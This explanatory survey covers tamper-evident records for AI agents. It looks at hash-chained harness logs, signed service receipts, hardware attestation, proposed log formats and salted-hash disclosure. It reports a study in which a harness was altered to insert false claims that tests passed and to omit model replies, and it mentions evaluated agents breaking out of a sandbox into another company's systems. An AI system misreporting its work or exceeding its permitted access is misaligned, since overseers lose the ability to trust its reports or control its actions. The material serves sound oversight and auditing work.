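*Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), is about the harness, the software that passes messages between a language model and its tools and also writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source harness for editing code, then modified aider to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph, falsely attributed to the model, reporting that the model had rerun the tests and all of them had passed.

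The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it had to, because it covered whatever aider wrote, including the false paragraph. This result shows a limit of self-kept logs but does not estimate how often a chain fails.

The second record came from a separate process that stood between aider and the model and logged every request and reply, along with the programs that started and the files that changed. The researchers checked each record against the other. A reply that appeared only in the outside log counted as an omission, and text that appeared only in aider's record counted as an invention. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods and flagged none of 28 unaltered aider records. Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false. It also covered only one harness, one kind of omission and one kind of invention, and the outside log recorded exactly the channel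 they falsified.

The researchers' later tests are better evidence. They made one change in each of 115 records from five harnesses, and the method found 109 of the changes. The comparison rules had not been written for these runs. With the exceptions they had named beforehand, the method also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after reading the records. They then stopped changing the rules and ran three of the harnesses with another company's model. The method found 64 of 66 changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

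The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to insert fabrications that would escape them. The rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line fix stopped every attempt in the second round but raised 2 false alarms on 21 unaltered records from one harness.

The outside log also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. When the model sends more than one tool call in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In the tests with the third company's model, this and a similar fault left 19 of 28 records incomplete, with 37 of the model's 412 tool calls missing. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, so the records mostly omitted attempts rather than completed actions, but an investigator might care just as much about what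 the model tried to do.

Reading a log carefully cannot replace checking it against a second record. Three language models read the 115 altered records from the first set of runs, and the best model flagged 49% of them, as well as 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

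The method's main limitation is that it assumes an honest operator. In the experiments, the same party ran both the agent and the outside log, and a software company that did the same could falsify both records. As a partial check, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. In later runs of two other harnesses, however, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. This check is also unavailable when the operator runs its own model. Even when the provider has copies, they cover only the conversation with the model, and a harness can put false information into that conversation. When the researchers had a harness report failed tests as passed to both the model and the record, only the log of running programs revealed the false report.

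### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Figuera's *Notarized Agents* moves the record further from the operator. Its protocol, Sello, has each service that an agent calls write and sign its own account of the call. In the invoice case, the manufacturer would be the agent's owner, the software company its operator and the bank the service. The steps would be as follows:

1. The agent carries a digital authorization token that includes the manufacturer's public encryption key. The issuer has signed the token, so the software company cannot substitute another key.
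2. The agent presents the token with its payment order. The bank checks the issuer's signature, then carries out or refuses the order.
3. The bank writes a receipt that contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and of its own reply.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the manufacturer can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. The bank sends the signed receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
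6. The manufacturer later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the proof and the bank's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

The software company lacks the bank's signing key and the manufacturer's decryption key, so it cannot forge or read receipts. Creating a receipt on a laptop took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log, so the timing excludes the time needed to reach a real one.

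A receipt from the bank would prove that the bank received a particular order. The receipt contains only a hash of the order, so the manufacturer would need a copy of the order to learn which account it specified. The receipt would not show whether the finance director approved, unless the request for approval also went through a service that issues receipts.

Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. An agent that uses only services outside the scheme produces no receipts, so its owner cannot distinguish it from an idle agent. As a possible remedy, selected services could send regular signals whether or not the agent calls them, but Figuera has not built this, and an operator could block the signals. A service can also conspire with the operator and sign a false receipt. The defence is to treat a receipt as suspicious if no other service corroborates it, since a real action often involves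 several services. Finally, the log may return only ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten will pass every check.

The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Issuing receipts takes a service some effort and mostly benefits other people, and a receipt may later be used as evidence against the service that signed it. Figuera suggests that services might take part if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them, though none of these conditions exists yet.

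Sello also helps owners more than their opponents. The supplier that never received its money couldn't find the bank's receipt in the log or decrypt it. Figuera sketches a version that would let a regulator decrypt receipts too, but has not built it.

### Mail gateways and authorization servers

Many firms already run systems that could supply a second record without a new protocol. Mail gateways and authorization servers answer different questions, and neither can replace the other:

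| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | That an email left, when, to whom and with which attachment | Whether anyone approved it, who used a shared account, and what left by another route |
| Authorization server | Who approved which action, and when | Whether the action took place, and what the approver understood |
| Model provider's copy | What the model received and replied | What the tools then did |
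| Signed receipt from a service | What the service received and how it responded | Anything done through services that issue no receipts |

Proving State C in the email case required both the gateway, to show the delivery, and the server, to show that no grant existed. An operator can also have the gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers an email. The gateway would then stop the unapproved email instead of only helping to prove the violation afterwards.

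The value of a second record depends on who could falsify both records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's own account with data from three monitors, which capture its messages to tools, its shell commands and its file changes. This comparison can expose an agent that misreports its work, but an operator that controls the monitors could alter both sides. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against using "verified" as a claim on its own. A report should identify who did the checking, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the agent and what risk remains.

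A second record is also a second copy of sensitive information. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields the decision rule needs and limiting access and storage time. For the email claim, the gateway can store an attachment's hash and discard the attachment.

### What recording before an action adds

Many recorders write an entry after the agent has acted, so if the recorder fails during a payment, the log may not show the payment. If the recorder writes one entry before the payment and another after it, a failure in between leaves the first entry without the second, and an investigator knows to ask the bank what happened. Writing an entry first can also preserve a record of refused actions, which have no outside effect to find. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) treats missing records as findings. For example, an outside effect with no record of a decision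 to carry it out suggests that the agent acted outside its controls.

Sharif's draft would require a high-risk system to log an entry before every payment, and describes that entry as proof that the decision to authorise came first. But the recorder supplies the label "before", and the hash chain stays valid even if the recorder wrote the entry an hour after the payment. To prove the sequence to an outsider, the software company would have to deposit the entry's hash with a witness before the bank received the payment order, so a single deposit each evening would be too late.

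Kamimura (2026), an Internet-Draft on AI systems that refuse requests, tries to use earlier log entries to test completeness. It requires the system to log each attempt before evaluating whether the request is safe. A verifier can then check that each attempt has an outcome, such as a refusal, a generated result or an error. This check will catch a system that logs an attempt and hides the refusal, but it will miss one that logs neither, because the log then shows no attempt without an outcome. According to the change notes in an earlier version, the transparency service does not enforce the requirement that each attempt have an outcome, so the verifier has to check it.

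Recording first is most useful when the action cannot proceed without it. A gateway could hold the only credentials for the bank account and record each payment order before forwarding it, so the agent could not pay through that account without leaving an entry. If the software company ran the gateway, it could still disable the recording or tamper with the entries before depositing them. If the manufacturer ran it, the manufacturer would have a record of every order from the agent that the software company could not edit, and could compare it with the company's log.

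## Which open formats have been proposed for AI agents, and how do they differ?

An expert who compares the manufacturer's gateway log with the software company's agent log must be able to read and check both. That is much easier if both follow a published format, and several companies have proposed such formats since early 2026. Most cite the European Union's AI Act as a reason.

### What European law requires

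The logging duties in the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses it, monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

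None of these articles prescribes a format, a hash or a signature, so a text file that an administrator can edit might satisfy Article 12. Article 12 lists particular contents, such as the period of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so the finance director could not rely on Article 12 for any log.

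The EU has also deferred these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The 19 August 2026 version of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail still gives the date as August 2026. It also says Article 12 requires following recognised standards, a duty that was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but not in the adopted law, and it applies the biometric list to every high-risk system. An operator using the draft's compliance checklist would therefore be checking against requirements that differ from the adopted law.

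Two formal standards may eventually fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers logging by AI systems. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, lists it as a final draft, the last stage before publication, and describes it as an information model that does not prescribe an interoperable format with protection against tampering. prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It matters more for compliance because, if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it will be presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers.

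Neither text is as open as the proposals below, which are free to read online, because ISO and the national standards bodies sell their documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that an overriding public interest required the Commission to release harmonised standards on request, but a draft that the Commission has not yet cited doesn't have that status. The price also makes claims of conformity harder to check. Sharif claims to support ISO/IEC 24970 but describes it as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, when its subject is logging. Readers can check the title for free, but they have to buy the text to check the rest of the claim.

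### The main proposals

Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are not standards and expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Authors also choose the "intended status" printed at the top of a draft. Sharif's draft lists the standards track as its intended status, but the IETF's page for its first version showed Sharif as the sole author, no IETF stream and no finding of consensus.

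The *Agent Audit Trail* is the broadest of the drafts. It defines records for seven kinds of event: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to other agents, escalations to people, errors, and changes such as the start of a session. The records are in JSON, a common text format with named fields. In Sharif's worked example, an agent sends £500 in 1.21 seconds and produces six records.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a single compressed file for a whole session, containing the log, a signature, the public key and a short Python program that checks the log. Although the "S" in the name stands for "standard", the document is an individual submission that does not seek standards status. A smaller version, of about 200 bytes, attests only to what one web page contained at one moment.

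Each of Sahu's *Action Receipts* is a single signed record that links to the one before. Sahu built them for places with no network connection, so a verifier needs only the records and a trusted copy of the signer's public key.

The format described in *The evidence.* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) covers shell commands, file reads, file edits and tool calls. Recorders must also log actions that a rule blocked, a person refused or a time limit cut off, because a log of only successful actions cannot show that a safeguard ever worked. The record has a field for whether the decision came from a user, a written rule or a safe default.

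Farley's draft *Signed decision receipts* deals with access control between machines. According to Sahu's survey of rival formats, it makes links between records optional, while a related draft by Marques requires them for regulatory use.

Other drafts adapt RFC 9943, the standard for transparency services, to agents. In Emirdag's profile, the operator signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log that accepts it. Its record layout comes from the *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026). Toraman and Mih have each written a profile that still allows records to be checked offline. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), co-written by one of RFC 9943's editors, proposes another alternative, so even people close to that standard have not settled on one format for agents.

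*TRACE* (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) describes the conditions under which an agent ran and relies on the processor to attest to them. It is not an Internet-Draft. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in August that it had taken on TRACE from OPAQUE, a seller of confidential computing.

| Format | Who signs | What it records | Outside service | How it hides content | Who controls it | Evidence of use |
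|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | The agent or a gateway; optional | Seven kinds of event | Optional timestamp | Plain hashes | One author | Outside programmers built on the first version, according to Sharif |
| Stone's AIVS | Whoever exports the session; optional | Actions, with inputs and outputs | None | Blanks out passwords and keys | One author | Stone's own software |
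| Sahu's Action Receipts | Software that enforces rules beside the agent | Attempted action, decision and outcome | None | Advises hashes in place of content | One author | Commercial macOS software, according to Sahu |
| Msebenzi's evidence.* | The operator | Commands, file access and tool calls | None beyond a published key | Hashes of tool inputs and results; commands may be readable | One author | One open-source program |
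| Emirdag's profile | The operator | Agent interactions | Independent transparency log | Replaces a redacted value with its hash | One author | A companion specification at version 0.1 |
| TRACE | Software in a protected environment | Software, model, policy and a hash of the tool calls | Chip maker's certificates; public registry | Hash of the tool calls | Linux Foundation | Nearly 135,000 downloads |

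### One record, field by field

Sahu's draft includes test records that other programmers can use to check their software. In one of them, somebody named Alice approves a request by Claude Code, an agent that writes software, to publish a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `step_id` | 01J8Z7QXB2 | A label for this step, unique within the log |
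| `action_id` | kriya.gate.approval | The kind of step, here an approval |
| `params` | Approver: alice; decision: approved; rule: npm-publish | The details |
| `success` | true | Whether the step succeeded |
| `ts_ms` | 1755300012000 | 23:20:12 UTC on 15 August 2025, by the signer's clock |
| `actor` | Agent: claude-code; user: alice | The agent, and the person it was working for |
| `prev_hash` | 18a2a79a… | The hash of the preceding record |
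| `public_key` | 8a88e3dd… | The key for checking the signature |
| `signature` | 891dc88a… | The signature over the first seven fields |

The previous record, made twelve seconds earlier, shows that the rule on publishing applied. The verifier must check the link and the signature, and must also compare the key with a copy from outside the log, because a forger can create a key and sign an entire false history with it. Sahu's last test changes "alice" to "mallory" in the earlier record. A correct program reports a bad signature in that record and a broken link in the next.

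The software that enforces the rules signed this record, not Alice, and it supplied her name as both approver and user. The record therefore does not prove that she approved anything. If the software company in the invoice dispute used this format, it could write the finance director's name into the same field. Here, `success` applies only to the approval step, and neither record shows whether the agent published the package.

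### Why two honest programs can disagree about a hash

A program has to serialise a record, or turn it into a string of bytes, before hashing it. JSON allows many strings for the same record. Programs can differ in the order of the fields and in how they write numbers. When a time falls exactly on a second, Python's standard library writes 1710252645.0 and JavaScript writes 1710252645. JavaScript also cannot hold the whole number 9007199254740993 exactly, and changes the last digit to 2. If an operator stores a 16-digit account number as a number, a verifier's program may hash a different account number without warning.

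Joining fields carelessly can give two different records the same bytes. Msebenzi's example joins a version label to a session number, so "x/0" followed by "123" gives the same string as "x/01" followed by "23". Someone could use this to move records from one session into another. AIVS originally joined its fields with colons, and Stone replaced that method in April 2026 to remove a weakness of this kind.

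The usual remedy is canonical serialisation, a strict set of rules under which every program should produce the same bytes. Sharif and Msebenzi both use an existing specification, RFC 8785. Stone's rules for AIVS are shorter, requiring sorted fields and no spaces but not specifying how to write numbers. AIVS hashes a time with fractions of a second, so a JavaScript checker that follows these rules could reject an honest log written in Python.

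Even with good rules, programs can handle rare inputs differently. For example, a record may contain the field "amount" twice, and many programs silently keep the last value. Msebenzi requires verifiers to reject such a record before hashing it, and to reject any number that their software cannot hold exactly. The only program that writes this format still accepts some numbers that are too large to represent.

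Sahu avoids the problem for the links between records. The `prev_hash` field contains the hash of the previous line exactly as the signer sent it, including its signature and any fields that the verifier doesn't recognise. The verifier must hash the bytes it received without changing them. Two programs can then agree on the chain even if they would write the same record differently.

The signature in Sahu's format still needs canonical serialisation. In the approval record, the sender put the rule before the approver, but the signature covers a version with those fields in alphabetical order, which a verifier has to rebuild. Sahu advises operators to avoid fractions and non-ASCII field names until a later revision settles how to treat them. Signed statements under RFC 9943 avoid this rebuilding too, because their signatures cover the payload's bytes as sent.

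Hashing exact bytes makes a log more fragile in storage. Some databases reorder the fields of a JSON record, and some editors reformat a file on saving. Either change would break the hash chain even if nobody had tampered with the log, so the operator has to archive the original lines. A log in Sharif's format would still verify after either change, because the verifier puts each record back into canonical form before hashing it.

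A mismatch therefore has more than one possible cause, and a checker should not call every mismatch a forgery. Msebenzi's checker returns VALID, INVALID or UNVERIFIABLE. According to the draft, readers must be able to tell a rewritten record from a key that the checker could not reach, but the prescribed order of checks partly defeats this. If someone rewrites the command in a signed record, the checker first finds that the command no longer matches its stored hash, returns UNVERIFIABLE and stops before testing the signature. A missing key gives the same verdict. To tell the two cases apart, the manufacturer's expert would need the detailed error message, which the draft permits but does not require.

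### What the hash covers

Formats with sound hash chains can protect very different amounts of information. AIVS hashes seven values for each action: the row number, the session, the type of action, the tool's name, its cost, the time and the previous hash. Stone leaves the inputs, outputs and error messages out of the hash so that operators can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain.

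Because of this omission, the log could not settle the invoice dispute. The tool's name would show that the agent made a payment, but the amount and account number would be among the unprotected inputs. The software company could change the account number after the complaint, and the checker in the bundle would still report that the session was "intact and unmodified". Stone also recommends storing the full source of any JavaScript the agent ran, with its hash, as cryptographic proof of what ran. Both are in the unprotected inputs, so somebody could replace them together. Adding a hash of the inputs to each row would fix this and still allow redaction.

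Sharif's draft does include such hashes and forbids operators from storing raw inputs and outputs in the log. But these are plain hashes, without the secret random value that stops an outsider from guessing the contents. The draft's own example contradicts its claim that nobody can recover the data from them. The input hash in the second record begins with the same digits as the SHA-256 hash of the word "test", and the hash of the tool's parameters matches that of an empty input. These are only placeholders, but a competitor could identify a supplier in the same way, by hashing each name in a trade directory and comparing the results with the log.

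Under Sharif's format, when a person exercises the legal right to have data erased, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, and the checker accepts the resulting break in the chain. Because the format does not tie the tombstone to an actual request, an operator could also use one to remove an awkward record, although the gap and its stated reason would stay visible.

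Sharif also recommends an "independent" recorder for higher levels of assurance, and claims that it has no incentive to omit or alter records. In the draft's payment example, a fictional company, Acme, owns both the agent and the gateway that records its actions. The gateway is independent of the agent but not of Acme, which is the party with a reason to change the log.

### What a chip can vouch for

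TRACE tries to make the recorder independent of the operator without moving it to another company. It uses hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about the software running on it. For the purchasing agent it would work roughly like this:

1. The software company starts its payment gateway in a protected environment, where the processor encrypts the memory so that the machine's administrators cannot read it.
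2. The processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. A verification service compares the measurement with the value it expects for approved software, and records its verdict.
5. The gateway signs a Trust Record with a key tied to that attestation.

The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* comes from a payments agent on an AMD processor. It contains the measurement, a hash of the policy in force, the setting "enforce", the sensitivity of the data, the number of tool calls (three) and a hash of those calls. It does not list the calls themselves, so anyone who wants to know what the agent did also needs the hashed transcript. TRACE therefore complements an action log but cannot replace one.

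The record includes some facts that the chip cannot measure. The chip can attest to the software and the policy file that it loaded. But the sample record also names Anthropic as the model's provider and gives a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a language model behaves. If the agent calls that model over the internet, the weights never enter the operator's machine, so the chip cannot measure them and the hash is only as reliable as whoever supplied it.

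The verifier also has to trust several parties and components, including the low-level code beneath the protected environment, according to an Agentic AI Foundation article on TRACE's reference implementation. The foundation adds that attestation cannot show whether the policy was the right one, and that the design assumes an attacker who works remotely or as a rogue administrator, without physical access to the machine. In an attack named TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory.

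This exception matters in disputes between an operator and its customers. If the software company owns the server, the party that the manufacturer distrusts has physical access to the machine. If the company rents the server from a cloud provider, it would need the provider's help to attach such a device, so the attestation is stronger evidence. A verifier should therefore find out where the machine was, but the sample record does not include its location.

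OPAQUE has promoted TRACE by citing an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's argument that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, and a Trust Record could have provided evidence of which policy was loaded, but it could not have shown that the policy blocked every way out of the sandbox. If the manufacturer's policy required approval for payments over $10,000, the chip could provide evidence that the gateway applied the rule, but not that the finance director gave the approval.

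### Offline checks or an outside log

The drafts disagree most sharply about whether a format should depend on an outside service. Sahu's draft requires none, because some operators work on networks with no outside connection and an auditor in a dispute cannot assume that a transparency service is honest. Stone likewise wants a file that anyone can check without contacting a server, a blockchain or an authority. Emirdag, by contrast, gives the log to a custodian independent of the operator.

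Sahu acknowledges that operators who need to detect records missing from the end of a log must store its latest hash and length somewhere else, and leaves the format for storing them to a future revision. Msebenzi's format has an optional closing statement with the number of records and the last hash, but the operator signs it with its own key, so it can also sign a statement for a shortened log.

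The choice is less stark than the drafts suggest. An operator needs a connection to deposit a hash, but a verifier can later check an RFC 9943 receipt offline. A verifier can check a single record in the *Evidence Envelope Specification* with only that record, the preceding hash and the signer's key, but a profile based on the specification uses an outside log. One of the specification's four steps is a "sequence completeness" check, which can detect a missing sequence number but not an unrecorded action.

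The main disagreement is over whether the deposit should be compulsory, and the answer depends on who will read the log. Sahu's format is enough for a factory with no outside connection that wants to know which of its own agents changed a setting. It would also reveal changes by an intruder who never obtains the signing key. It is not enough in a dispute with the operator, because the operator holds the key. With a compulsory deposit, however, the custodian charges fees, learns when and how often the agent acts, and may go out of business before the dispute begins. An isolated site could reduce these problems by carrying one signed hash a day to an outside witness.

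Because the deposit is optional, two vendors can truthfully claim to follow the same format when only one of them makes deposits, and only that vendor's log would help the manufacturer. A buyer therefore has to specify the deposit in the contract, along with the witness and the interval.

### Who controls the formats

Anyone may read and implement these formats, but permission to use a text does not by itself grant permission to use the inventions it describes. The IETF requires contributors to disclose any of their own patents that they know to cover a draft, but does not oblige them to license those patents for free. TRACE uses a Creative Commons licence that permits copying and adaptation but expressly excludes patents. Msebenzi's program uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants rights to contributors' patents that their code would infringe, but not to patents that outsiders hold. A competitor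 who wants to build on one of these formats would need a patent promise from its authors as well as a copyright licence.

Most of the people who wrote these drafts work for companies that sell related products, and in places this affects the design. Every record in the Agent Audit Trail must include a trust level from L0 to L4, as defined in Sharif's own draft on agent identity, so a company that adopts the log format also adopts part of that identity scheme. Msebenzi's program looks for keys on Msebenzi's company website by default, although operators who follow the draft will publish their own. TRACE's list of supported platforms includes an option named "opaque", and implementers who want it have to contact the maintainers.

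TRACE has the widest support. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi developed it with OPAQUE, and the Linux Foundation has promised governance that no single vendor controls. It is less clear who will make the technical decisions. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements. Neutral governance would not change the chip makers' role, since a rival may write its own TRACE checker but cannot certify a processor on AMD's behalf.

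The evidence of use is weak for every format. TRACE's download count covers its first ten weeks and includes automated downloads by other software, so it is a poor measure of how many agents produce Trust Records. Sahu reports four independent programs that check receipts, but one is a different mode of another, and the draft does not identify any that came from another company. A better test is whether two unrelated companies can write identical records of the same event. Msebenzi names this as the next milestone, which requires someone outside the project to write a second program that signs records.

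The formats are incompatible even where they use the same cryptography. Sharif hashes the canonical form of the previous record including its signature, Msebenzi hashes the canonical form without the signature, Stone hashes seven fields, and Sahu hashes the bytes as sent. Sahu takes the number of similar proposals as evidence that the need is real, but a regulator who receives logs from many companies would also need to maintain a separate checker for each format.

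Operators can't rely on converting signed logs to another format later, because rewriting a log invalidates its signature. The converter could sign the new version, but readers would then have to trust the converter. An operator that chooses a format today therefore has to keep the original bytes, the public keys and a working checker for as long as anyone might dispute what its agent did.

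## How can a record be checked by someone who may not read all of it?

An operator that keeps its log for years also keeps the supplier prices, personal data and passwords in it. The usual advice is to log a hash of sensitive content instead of the content. Sahu recommends this for Action Receipts because operators keep receipts for a long time and export them to outsiders, which spreads their contents further than those of an ordinary log. But a hash protects the content only if nobody can guess what the content is.

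### When a hash gives the content away

A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values. Someone who finds its hash in a log can hash all of them and look for the match. At a billion tries a second, which a single graphics card can manage, this takes ten seconds. Many other things that agents handle are as easy to guess or easier:

| Hashed value | Possible values | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
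|---|---|---|
| An approval, yes or no | 2 | Effectively none |
| A payment of up to $100,000, to the cent | 10 million | 0.01 seconds |
| A 16-digit card number from a known issuer | 1 billion | 1 second |
| A ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| 16 random bytes | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | About 10<sup>22</sup> years |

A card number is easier to guess than its length suggests. Guessing sixteen unknown digits would take almost four months, but the first six can identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, which leaves nine to guess.

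Hashing several fields together multiplies the number of combinations someone would have to guess. An unknown amount and an unknown ten-digit account number have 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, which would take about three years to guess. But an opponent in a dispute usually knows some of the fields. The manufacturer already knows what it paid and when, so it would have to guess only the account number.

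Plain hashes also reveal repetition. If the same supplier's name appears in 40 records, the same hash appears 40 times, and a competitor can count the orders without knowing the name. A proof about one record can also expose another. To prove that record 3 was in Monday's log, the software company hands over h4, the hash of record 4, in which the agent replaced the supplier's bank details. An expert who knows the layout and everything in record 4 except the new account number can find that number from h4 in ten seconds.

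### Salts, and who has to keep them

The remedy is to add a secret random value, called a salt, before hashing. With a salt of 16 random bytes, someone who guesses the phone number correctly still can't confirm it without also guessing the salt. Each value needs its own salt, because if a whole log shared one, the first disclosure would open every other hash in the log to guessing.

A salt does not let the software company replace "no reply" with "approved" undetected, because the company would need a second salt that produced the same hash with the new content, and finding one is infeasible.

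But somebody has to keep the salt for as long as anyone may need to check the content, because without it the expert cannot test even a genuine copy of the record against the hash. If only the software company holds the salts, it can block the check on an unfavourable record by discarding that record's salt. The company could instead give the manufacturer the salts for the manufacturer's own records on the day it creates them, or deposit them with a third party.

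A keyed hash uses one secret key for many values instead of a separate salt for each. One key is easier to manage, but a verifier who receives it to check one value can also test guesses at all the others and produce valid hashes for content the operator never logged.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail leaves out the salt, and Sahu's advice to log a hash does not mention one. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's contents but puts a hash of the unencrypted contents in the readable part of the record, and Bindschaedler and colleagues describe no salt for that hash. The contents of a typical event are long enough to resist guessing, but those of an approval event with a standard prompt and two possible replies may not be. Encryption does not help in that case, because a guesser can check each guess against the hash without decrypting anything. Figuera's Sello avoids the problem by encrypting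 the whole receipt, including its hashes.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks and logs an agent's tool calls on a separate machine. For each user message, the gateway issues a QR code receipt that contains a hash of the message and stays readable after forwarding, compression and screenshots. If the message was "yes, pay it", anyone who can read the code in a screenshot could confirm that by hashing a few likely replies.

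In its guidelines on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) considers hashes without a salt or key generally insufficient to keep personal data confidential on a public blockchain. The EU's national privacy regulators agree on how to apply data-protection law through the Board.

### Opening some fields and keeping others closed

Selective disclosure means revealing chosen records or fields while proving that they belong to the original log. Salts make this possible for individual fields within a record. Suppose the record of the approval request has five fields: the approver, the prompt she saw, the reply, the time and an internal risk score.

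1. The recorder draws a new salt for each field.
2. It hashes each salt together with the field's name and value.
3. It stores the five hashes in the record, and adds the record to the chain and the tree as usual.
4. During the dispute, the software company gives the expert the five hashes, plus the name, value and salt of two fields, the reply and the time.
5. The expert recomputes those two hashes, finds them among the five, and checks the record against Monday's root.

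The expert learns that three other fields exist but not what they contain. Sahu's draft cites a separate draft by Mih for this kind of disclosure, and notes that operators could add it without changing the signature or the chain. The draft forbids hiding the links between records, because then nobody could check the records' order.

The operator chooses which fields to open, and accurate fields can mislead when related ones stay closed. A record might contain the reply "approved" in one field and a $5,000 limit on that approval in another. If the software company opened only the first field, every hash would match, but the expert would wrongly conclude that the approval had no limit. A format can prevent this by listing fields that an operator must always open together.

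Redactable signatures are useful when the party that wants to hide part of a record is not the one that signed it. The manufacturer may have a signed bank statement with 40 transactions and want to show a court only one. With an ordinary signature, the statement would fail verification once the other 39 were removed. A redactable signature stays valid for what remains, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new one from the bank. The simplest version is an ordinary signature over a list of salted hashes, with the manufacturer holding the salts. More complex versions let the signer mark parts that nobody may remove. Some also hide the fact that anything was removed, which would be a serious defect in an action log because a missing entry may be the most important thing an investigator finds.

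### Three records out of a thousand

Opening whole records is a question of handing over the right keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues wanted an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand to be able to read those three and no others. An operator could create a thousand independent keys and store them all. The Agent Flight Recorder instead calculates every key from one master secret, using a standard one-way function called HKDF:

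K<sub>t</sub> = HKDF(master secret, batch t)

k<sub>t,i</sub> = HKDF(K<sub>t</sub>, event i)

The first line gives each batch of events a key, and the second uses the batch key to give each event its own. Since the function is one-way, nobody can use an event key to work out the batch key or another event's key.

Suppose the log has 1,000 events in ten batches of 100, and the auditor wants events 212, 213 and 640. The first two are in batch 3 and the last is in batch 7. For each event, the operator provides the encrypted contents, the event key, the readable record and a proof of seven hashes. The auditor decrypts the contents, hashes them, and compares the result with the hash in the record. The auditor then uses the record and the seven hashes to compute the root of the batch, combines that root with the value for the previous batch, and checks that the result matches the value on the public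 ledger. The proofs for all three events total 672 bytes, and the auditor cannot read the other 997 events.

Suppose the opponent does not believe these are the only relevant events, and persuades a court to order the operator to hand over the key to batch 3. With that key, the opponent can read all 100 events in the batch, because their identifiers are unencrypted in the records and each one can be put into the second formula to calculate its event key. With the key to batch 7 as well, the opponent can read 200 events to investigate three. The master secret would open all 1,000 events and any that the recorder later encrypts with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme gives selective disclosure when the operator cooperates with an audit, but not when someone compels the operator to hand over a higher-level key.

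With independent keys, a court order would expose only the events its wording covers, though a court could still order the operator to disclose everything. The keys also need little storage, since a million 32-byte keys take up 32 megabytes. An operator that prefers a hierarchy of keys could arrange it by customer instead of by time. The batch in the example contains everything the agent did for anyone during those 100 events, so its key exposes people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A key for the manufacturer's events would expose only those events.

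### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for example when the operator no longer needs the data or had no right to collect them. There are exceptions for data that the operator has a legal duty to keep, or needs to bring or defend a legal claim, so the software company could refuse to erase the finance director's approval during the dispute. When no exception applies, the company has to erase the data, even though the log is designed to make removals detectable.

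If the operator deletes the whole record, the hash in the next record no longer matches anything. Designers avoid this by separating the content from the part that the chain covers. In aiAuthZ, each row of the log contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which covers the decision and hashes of the content. Separate encrypted columns hold the content. To erase it, the gateway clears those columns, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction in a new chain entry. The row stays, so a verifier who recomputes the chain still gets the right hashes. Kodathala concludes that a log can allow erasure and still keep an unbroken history, because the content is gone while the fact and outcome of every decision remain provable.

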